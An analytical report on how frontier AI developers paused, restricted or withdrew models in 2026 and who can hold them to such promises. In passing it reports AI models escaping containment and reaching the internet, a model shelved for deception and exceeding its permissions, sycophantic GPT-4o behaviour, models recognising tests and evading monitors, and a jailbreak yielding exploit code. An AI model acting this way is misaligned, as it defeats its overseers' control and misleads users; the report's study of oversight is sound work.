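The other large developers also restricted releases, but there is much less evidence to examine. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was still in its evaluation period in late October, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Google's releases suggest that its caution was brief. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claimed first place for the last of them in a ranking of coding agents, Freedom Bunker reports. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

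Anthropic didn't wait for OpenAI either, and launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause and ten days after Amodei had asked the industry to slow down. At the end of September, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic, which he thought was ahead, could hold back its strongest models until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

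### The cases side by side

| What stopped | Who decided | Trigger | Written beforehand? | How long | What lifted it | What outsiders verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Mythos | Anthropic | Danger to the public | No | February to June | Anthropic's judgment | No check reported | Part of a several-month lead |
| Research runs with code or internet tools | OpenAI | July break-in | No | Varied by workload | New controls, one workload at a time | No check of the halt reported | Research delays |
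| RL training of models meant for release | OpenAI | July break-in | No | Two weeks | Better isolation and monitoring | No check of the dates reported | Research delays |
| Largest RL run | OpenAI | Break-in and Astra's abilities | Only partly | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements | No check reported | Delay to later versions of Astra |
| Astra work below the new security standard | OpenAI | Possible Critical cyber ability | Yes | From 7 August, with much still paused on 18 August | Moving each workload to safer systems | OpenAI planned outside tests of Astra's abilities | Research and release delays |
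| External cyber tests and riskier RL environments | Anthropic | Probably models reaching outside systems | No | Several weeks | Unknown | No check reported | Unknown |
| Release of Muse | Meta | Safety and security concerns | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No check reported | Unknown |
| Frontier training and internal use | OpenAI | Model reached the internet | No | 20 September to 1 October | Repairs and attack tests | METR and Redwood had not verified fixes from a separate review | 11 days of RL training |
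| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Deception and exceeding permission | No | From 28 September | OpenAI hoped to retrain the base model instead | No check reported | One planned release |
| Wider access to Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Evaluation before wider release | Unknown | At least until late October | Unknown | No check reported | Unknown |
| Pretraining of the next Claude | Anthropic | Wish for better security and alignment | No | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction | No audit reported, but a legal duty not to mislead investors | Part of its lead, and staff time |
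| General release of new frontier models | Anthropic | Weak detection of misuse | No | Open-ended | Better detection | No check reported | Delayed sales |
| Use of a new frontier model to improve its successors | Anthropic | Arrival of the model | Yes, from 30 November | 14 days | End of the period | No check reported | Slower research |

### What led developers to stop

Incidents caused more of these training halts than thresholds did. The July break-in is especially awkward for OpenAI's framework because the models that broke into Hugging Face were all below Critical, the level at which the framework requires a halt to development. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not designated any earlier model as Critical. The danger came from poor containment and from what the models were inclined to do, as well as from their capabilities.

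These halts don't show that developers keep promises that go against their interests. After a break-in, a company faces angry victims, worried regulators and the risk of another incident within days. In the earlier inequality, rL has risen and may exceed C, so a short pause is in the company's own interest. A promise would be tested when the danger is only predicted, rivals are close and nothing embarrassing has happened yet. The restriction of Astra in August came closest to this, but OpenAI was already rebuilding its research security because of the break-in, so it gave up less by restricting Astra as well.

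The discretionary delays are better evidence that leaders will sometimes accept losses for safety. Mythos is the best example, because Anthropic held back a usable product for four months and believes it lost part of its lead. But a company that delays at its own discretion can stop doing so without breaking a promise.

There is no clear case in which a developer interrupted pretraining. OpenAI described what it restarted in October as RL training and internal use, and Anthropic postponed a run that had not begun. A half-finished pretraining run is much harder to give up because it may already have used a large part of its budget.

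### How much to believe about the six-week delay

Tech Trenches makes the sceptical case. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining date or will see the new run begin. Anthropic alone decides when the security and alignment work is good enough. The company also kept selling new products, with Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. After the listing, it presented the delay as leadership, though it had previously disclosed it to investors as a risk.

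Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the essay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The rise is poor evidence that the delay cost the company nothing. Investors had known about the delay for five weeks, and the essay lengthened it by perhaps two weeks. An index provider was also adding the stock to its indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. Tech Trenches concedes that it can't tell how much of the rise came from the essay.

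The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay is real, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic warned that pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors, and said it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to compete. Anthropic must also pay for some of its enormous cloud contracts whether or not it uses the computers, so a delay saves less money than it might seem.

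Other parts of the filing are less flattering. Mowshowitz, who read it closely, concluded that Anthropic doesn't intend to slow the frontier on its own and plays down its willingness to pay for safety. He also says the core of its business plan is using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A 14-day wait is a small concession compared with that plan, but it does delay the activity the company most wants to speed up.

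Anthropic says it has moved dozens of specialists to security in recent months and is moving over 100 more, about 2% of its workforce of roughly 5,300. It also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Work on this scale makes it unlikely that the delay is only public relations, although the company would have needed to do some of this work whenever training began.

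Anthropic could also afford to wait. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its share offering raised another $81 billion. With that much money, it would lose ground to rivals by delaying but wouldn't risk running out of cash. The delay therefore looks like a genuine but moderate sacrifice, and it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a delay threatened its survival.

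Embedded evaluators could settle some of the doubts by checking the training schedule and the records of who used a new model during its first 14 days. Anthropic has begun working with them, but Mowshowitz argues that developers are not giving evaluators all the employee-like access they promised. Anthropic is supposed to stop if Amodei discovers that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would discover this. In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so the evidence would have to change a strongly held view.

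### Safety cases as lift conditions

On 28 September, eight days into its second training pause, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that other safety-critical industries used these structured arguments long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. OpenAI's proposal applies this idea to training, when a model may be capable but has not yet learned to behave safely.

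Under OpenAI's proposal, a training run would stop unless somebody could give good reasons to continue it, whereas runs normally continue by default. This condition for lifting a pause would apply to every run, so nobody would first have to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, and executives would gain nothing by finding that it had fallen just short of one. Executives would still have a reason to accept a weak safety case.

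A reviewer would have to examine whether a company's safeguards are likely to fail together. Suppose a company claims that its run has a 1% chance of a model escaping containment, and that its monitors would miss 10% of escapes. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is 0.1%. But a model capable of escaping may also be good at hiding, and if the monitors would miss half of such escapes, the chance is 0.5%, five times as high. The weakness that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring is a reason not to assume independence.

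OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which models misbehave. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complications. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, but within a month it shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, for behaving worse. A safety case that was sound for one model may therefore not hold for the next, so each training run would need its own.

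If the minimum, "structured safety documentation", is enough, a developer could satisfy the rule with a well-organised description of its safeguards, much as OpenAI could end the framework's halt by specifying its safeguards. A firm condition for lifting a pause would also need a published standard of acceptable risk and a reviewer with the power to refuse.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had begun using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI has therefore not promised that anyone outside the team making the decisions must approve them.

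## Withdrawing or restricting a system already in use

Most of the halts in 2026 withheld a model from people who did not have it yet. Withdrawing a model that people already use is harder for developers, and they promise to do it less often and in weaker language.

### Why stopping after release is harder

Once a model is on sale, people organise their work around it. A business that uses one model to answer customers' questions has to test a replacement and rewrite its instructions before it can switch. A developer that withdraws the model loses revenue, perhaps permanently if customers move to a rival, and may have contracts that oblige it to keep the service running. All of this raises C, the cost of stopping.

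Withdrawal may also achieve less, which lowers r. A criminal who has already obtained dangerous instructions keeps them. A developer can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies of weights it has published. *Deployment corrections* (2023) proposes that leading developers prepare to restrict released models, for instance by blocking particular users. The proposal excludes downloadable models such as Llama-2 because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". Once such a model is released, a stop condition can no longer have much effect.

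Outsiders can't see whether a developer has stopped a training run, but users notice within minutes when a model stops answering, so a promise to withdraw a model is easier to police in that respect. The evidence of danger may also be better once a model is in use, since it can include real harm as well as test scores. A developer could still keep that evidence to itself, or relaunch nearly the same model under another name.

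### What the frameworks promise about withdrawal

| Framework | Before release | Once the system is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | No deployment without adequate safeguards | Replace the model with a weaker one if milder measures fail; delete the weights if the company cannot secure them |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | "Will delay" in two situations that depend on competitors | No separate condition for withdrawal |
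| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | "Do not deploy" at the "High" threshold without sufficient safeguards | No commitment to withdraw |
| xAI, December 2025 | Numerical limits on dangerous answers and dishonesty | "May temporarily fully shut down" a system that makes a catastrophic event likelier |
| xAI, June 2026 | "Will only proceed" if the risks are acceptable | The same "may", for a system that makes "a risk" likelier |

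The word "deployment" is part of the difficulty because it can mean launching a model or continuing to serve it. Anthropic now promises to "delay" deployment in some situations, but a developer cannot delay a launch that has already happened. Anthropic's current policy has no equivalent to the earlier version's section on restricting deployment.

Anthropic must still say in its regular Risk Reports whether the benefits of its released models justify their risks, but no finding in a report would oblige it to withdraw a model.

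Vagueness about who decides also matters more after release, because a company can spend weeks deciding whether to launch a model but may have only hours to act if attackers are already using it. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who made the final decision on major steps such as a pause, or who could veto it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

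At 5:21 pm that Friday, the company received an order from the US Commerce Department, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals anywhere, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its other models running.

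The order was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

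Neither ground fitted the order well. It applied to foreigners from every country, and it treated reading a model's answers over the internet as receiving an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that users never see the model's weights or source code, and concludes that the legal basis was "novel and uncertain". A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic also disagreed with it but complied, perhaps partly because of the threat reported in the PYMNTS headline *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

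The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same demonstration.

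If that is right, the suspension removed very little danger. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government may have had other concerns, which its letter didn't specify. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", as S&P Global (2026) reports. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to.

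The department restored access in two steps. On 26 June it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again after determining that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes as an 18-day standoff. Customers could use Fable 5 again the next day.

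In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. But the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

A 99% block rate also gives less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Anthropic responds that the few responses that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

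The suspension is not evidence either way about whether Anthropic keeps its promises, because it did not carry out a condition set in advance. The government had not published a threshold that Fable 5 then crossed, and Anthropic's policy contained no promise to withdraw a model over a jailbreak. The company had said at launch that it expected people to find jailbreaks. It argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

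Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 does show that a developer can withdraw its newest model worldwide in an evening and survive. Anthropic said this affected hundreds of millions of people, yet five months later investors bought $81 billion of its shares. That weakens the claim that withdrawal is commercially unthinkable. But the circumstances were favourable. Fable 5 was three days old, so few businesses can have depended on it. The older Claude Opus 4.8 was still available, and customers could blame the government rather than Anthropic.

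OpenAI lost less in the same month. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. OpenAI lost some early sales, but it did not have to take anything away from its customers.

After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

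This new if-then commitment about released models is useful, but it is not a stop condition because Anthropic does not promise to switch anything off. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A rule that took effect only at that point would limit the damage but come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

### GPT-4o and the pressure from users

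OpenAI has shown that it can reverse a release quickly. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version about three days after completing the update. It later admitted that some testers had sensed a problem before the release, but that it had gone ahead because its measurements and early users' reactions looked good. Reversing the update required little sacrifice, since customers kept the product and got back a version that most of them preferred.

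OpenAI found it harder to remove GPT-4o altogether. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner. Within about a day, Sam Altman said that paying customers would get it back, and they soon did. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, with two weeks' notice. The company said that by then only about 0.1% of users chose it on a given day.

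OpenAI reversed the April update because the model behaved badly, and it made the August withdrawal to simplify its product range. Neither withdrawal was related to catastrophic risk.

The August case is still a warning. Users of a popular but dangerous model would feel its loss at once, while nobody would see the disaster its withdrawal prevented. OpenAI gave way over a product decision in about a day. It might have held out longer if it had removed the model for safety reasons, but it would have had to explain those reasons to people who had seen no harm themselves.

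The later retirement went more smoothly because OpenAI had spent six months moving people to newer models. Developers could not count on having that long to withdraw a model, but they could make withdrawal easier by always keeping a safer model ready as a replacement, as Anthropic could with Opus 4.8.

### xAI's shutdown clause and Grok

xAI had an explicit shutdown clause when it faced a scandal over a running system. In the framework that xAI (2025) updated on 30 December, the company wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Around the same time, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people. Grok produced sexualised images of women and, in some cases, of children.

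On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Several days later, X announced that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British communications regulator had opened an investigation, but xAI did not shut Grok down.

It hadn't promised to, since the clause uses only the word "may" and covers only catastrophic events, which the framework does not define. Its closest definition, taken from Californian law, is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The images did serious harm to many people, but probably not harm of that sort.

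The episode is still a fair test of how xAI uses its discretion. The "relevant system" could have been the image editor alone, so xAI could have followed its clause by switching off the editor on the first day "until we have developed a more targeted response", while keeping the rest of Grok running. Instead, it left the editor running and restricted it in stages, and the first restriction still let anyone who paid keep using it. Since xAI was this slow to suspend one feature when the harm was already public, there is little reason to expect that it would shut down a whole model because of a forecast.

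In June 2026, xAI (2026) replaced "a catastrophic event" in the clause with "a risk". The new trigger is much wider, since almost any fault makes some risk more likely, and it could plausibly cover another scandal like the one in January. But xAI kept the word "may", so the clause still never requires it to stop.

The same document says more firmly that xAI "will only proceed" with the development, sale or use of a model if it finds the model's systemic risks acceptable. Read literally, "use" includes a model that is already running, so xAI would have to stop using one whose risk had become unacceptable. That is hard to reconcile with a clause that only permits xAI to stop. If the two conflict, xAI will decide which one to follow.

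### Anthropic's limits on military use

In early 2026 Anthropic was under heavy pressure from the Pentagon, which wanted to use its deployed Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million to supply the US military, but it kept its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Officials threatened to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which would discourage defence contractors from using its products. They also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private companies for national defence.

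Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would apply the supply-chain label. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. Neither ruling was a final decision on whether the government had acted lawfully.

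The confrontation ended with Anthropic keeping its limits and losing the customer. Its relations with other parts of the government recovered fairly quickly. Anthropic says it worked closely with the Commerce Department, the Treasury and national security agencies for about ten weeks before the end of June.

The contract was a small part of the cost. Its full value of $200 million was less than 2% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was running at about $14 billion in February. The supply-chain label was a much bigger threat because it could drive away other customers, and Anthropic told the court that it might lose billions of dollars. Its leaders accepted that risk for a principle they had stated in advance.

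In the same week, Anthropic removed its pause commitment, arguing that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead. It could have used the same argument to give in to the Pentagon, since a rival could supply the military if Anthropic refused. Anthropic refused anyway, and a rival did supply the military.

Several differences help to explain this. The limits were simple, so Anthropic could tell whether it was giving them up without interpreting an ambiguous test result. The dispute was public, so the company could not have conceded quietly. Refusing also won it admirers among customers and staff, which offset some of the loss. Most importantly, Anthropic could turn down one customer and continue to train better models, whereas a pause would have threatened its place at the frontier. The dispute is good evidence that a developer can keep a clear, public limit despite a large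 loss, but weaker evidence that one would keep a promise to stop the work on which the whole company depends.

### Whether the switch works

A company that decides to withdraw or restrict a model must also be able to do it. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 quickly, but it could only switch the model off for everyone, not for foreign nationals alone. A developer that can disable one feature or cut off one group of users has less reason to hesitate than one that must choose between doing nothing and shutting out every customer. Restoring access also took more work because Anthropic sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well, and had to turn them back on there.

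Stopping an AI agent is more urgent, because the agent keeps acting until someone stops it. In OpenAI's September incident, which led to its second training pause, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. This happened inside the company, but the same weakness could affect a released system.

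Detection worked well, which makes the delay afterwards more worrying. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 900 in two and a half hours. If this alarm was one of the most serious kind, which OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers, the run continued about two hours too long.

OpenAI said that it would not resume training the model involved and would start a new run with further work on alignment. Its other changes, such as cutting frontier training off from the internet, mostly make an escape less likely. A shutdown mechanism needs separate tests, in which staff trigger it without warning during a real run and measure how long everything takes to stop. A manual backup needs the same kind of test, because a person who has acknowledged an alarm may assume that the automatic system is already handling it.

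## Who can hold a developer to its promise

A shutdown mechanism only helps if someone can see that its trigger has occurred, has the authority to order a stop, and is willing to accept what they would lose by ordering it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies a similar test from political theory, under which a company is accountable if others can observe its conduct, make it justify itself to a competent body, and impose consequences. That test leaves out what the enforcer could lose, which matters here because many of the people with authority over AI companies also own shares in them.

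### Safety officers, trustees and directors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is well placed to see whether a condition has been met, because the officer helps decide that. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company, took over the role in 2024. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Kaplan later told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". He may be right, but he is not an independent check on the company because he has a stake in it.

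The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove directors, eventually a majority of the board. They have appointed directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, but are not publicly known to have removed one or stopped a launch.

The trust also has a veto when Anthropic justifies a risky model largely by pointing to its rivals' models. In other cases, the trustees could stop a training run only by replacing directors until the board was willing to overrule the chief executive, which would be slow. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

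OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group only advises the chief executive, and in 2025 the company gave the group's leaders one-year terms, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The Safety and Security Committee, however, can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. Its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

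OpenAI confirmed this power in an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They had leverage because OpenAI wanted to restructure, and Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* reports that they had told its board the plan was "subject to review". The agreement also requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions.

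The committee has two weaknesses as an enforcer. Its stated power covers releases, but the July break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing. Its members must put the mission first, but the foundation owned about a quarter of the company after the restructuring, so a long halt could cost the foundation billions of dollars. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so.

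OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was reinstated within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, reportedly played a key role in the dismissal but then supported Altman's return, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The episode showed that the board couldn't uphold a decision against opposition from staff and investors, although it was not enforcing a stop condition. Meta's directors have even less power, because Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

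### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The company's listing in November 2026 did not change this duty, but made suing over it much easier for shareholders. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a private company need 2% of its shares to bring such a case, while in a listed company shares worth $2 million are enough. If Anthropic is worth $2 trillion, a 2% stake costs $40 billion.

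Investors can now sue more easily, whether they think Anthropic takes too many risks or gives up too much money for safety. They would probably lose either way, because courts accept a balance struck by informed directors with no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. People who own no shares can't sue over this duty at all, even if they would be the victims of a catastrophe.

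The listing has probably had more effect through disclosure. In documents for investors, Anthropic revealed its pretraining delay and its finding about automated research. It must now publish regular financial reports, and investors can sue if it misleads them about a risk and the share price falls when the truth comes out. But they would be suing to recover their losses, not to make the company stop. Fear of such lawsuits also gives company lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may" in the next version of the policy.

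### Employees

Employees are often the first to know that a company is ignoring its own policy. They can't order it to stop, and they risk their jobs by objecting. As a group they have more influence, because developers compete for a small number of skilled researchers. OpenAI's staff showed this in 2023 when their pressure helped bring back the chief executive the board had fired, though they weren't trying to restrain him.

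By early October 2026, 1,386 people had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post by one of them, OpenAI safety researcher Jasmine Wang, who estimated that the signers made up 8–10% of staff at frontier developers. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher had also resigned and issued dire warnings about the technology, and that lawmakers took notice.

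Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Wang and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the July break-in. He said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

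OpenAI denied this and said it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. It said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and that their misconduct went beyond sharing it with an outside organisation. Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers wrote to the Safety and Security Committee that the firings had frightened their former colleagues, which could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing them.

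OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He had sent some board members a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient", according to Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*. OpenAI accused him of leaking a different document. He said he had removed anything sensitive from it, and that staff often shared documents this way.

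California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally.

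These protections don't extend to reports to METR or other private evaluators, although evaluators may understand the evidence better than a prosecutor would. An employee who thinks a model has crossed a threshold may therefore have much less protection if they tell an evaluator working in the same office than if they tell the state.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside assessors work inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These *embedded evaluators* would help outsiders check whether a condition has been met. Before these promises, outsiders mostly saw what developers chose to send them.

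Anthropic's arrangement began first, with six METR employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to its systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team must be financially independent of Anthropic and may not share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

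METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic gives other evaluators less, and those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need its approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its programme with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

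The table compares the most detailed terms from each company.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; with others, Apollo must involve OpenAI first |
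| Off limits | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Power to order a stop | None | None |

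Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This right is useful because repeated refusals would be informative, but a company can still keep an awkward fact out of a report while the evaluator looks for other evidence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

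In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

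Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's project is smaller than the one it had proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral critic either.)

Investigators with access to a developer may still not understand what they find. METR and Redwood's investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the July break-in and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Models may also recognise when they are being tested, so an evaluator could see every file in the company and still misjudge the model. Rost thinks disclosure can't solve this problem.

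Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks but accepts that the comparison is imperfect, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic chose METR as an evaluator, whereas a bank can't choose its regulator. METR can only publish what it finds, while American bank regulators can order a bank to end an unsafe practice.

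Publication still raises the chance that others will notice a breach, and so raises B, the least a developer can lose by getting out of its promise. METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic shows that an assessor can publish an uncomfortable finding, even if much of the evidence behind it stays redacted. Evaluators lose no revenue if a developer stops, but they may lose their access if the company doesn't renew the arrangement.

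### Promises made to the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems.

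The accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it creates no common, government-appointed auditor and sets no standard testing method. The auditor reports to the company's board committee, which could presumably order a halt to fix a problem, but the accord doesn't specify when it must. OpenAI cites its embedded evaluators as support for its commitments under the accord.

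The companies' record on earlier promises to the White House is mixed. Sixteen companies, fifteen in 2023 and one in 2024, made eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They gave a company one point on a question if its public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and no points otherwise.

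The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which joined last, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic and Google, took the top six places and all scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

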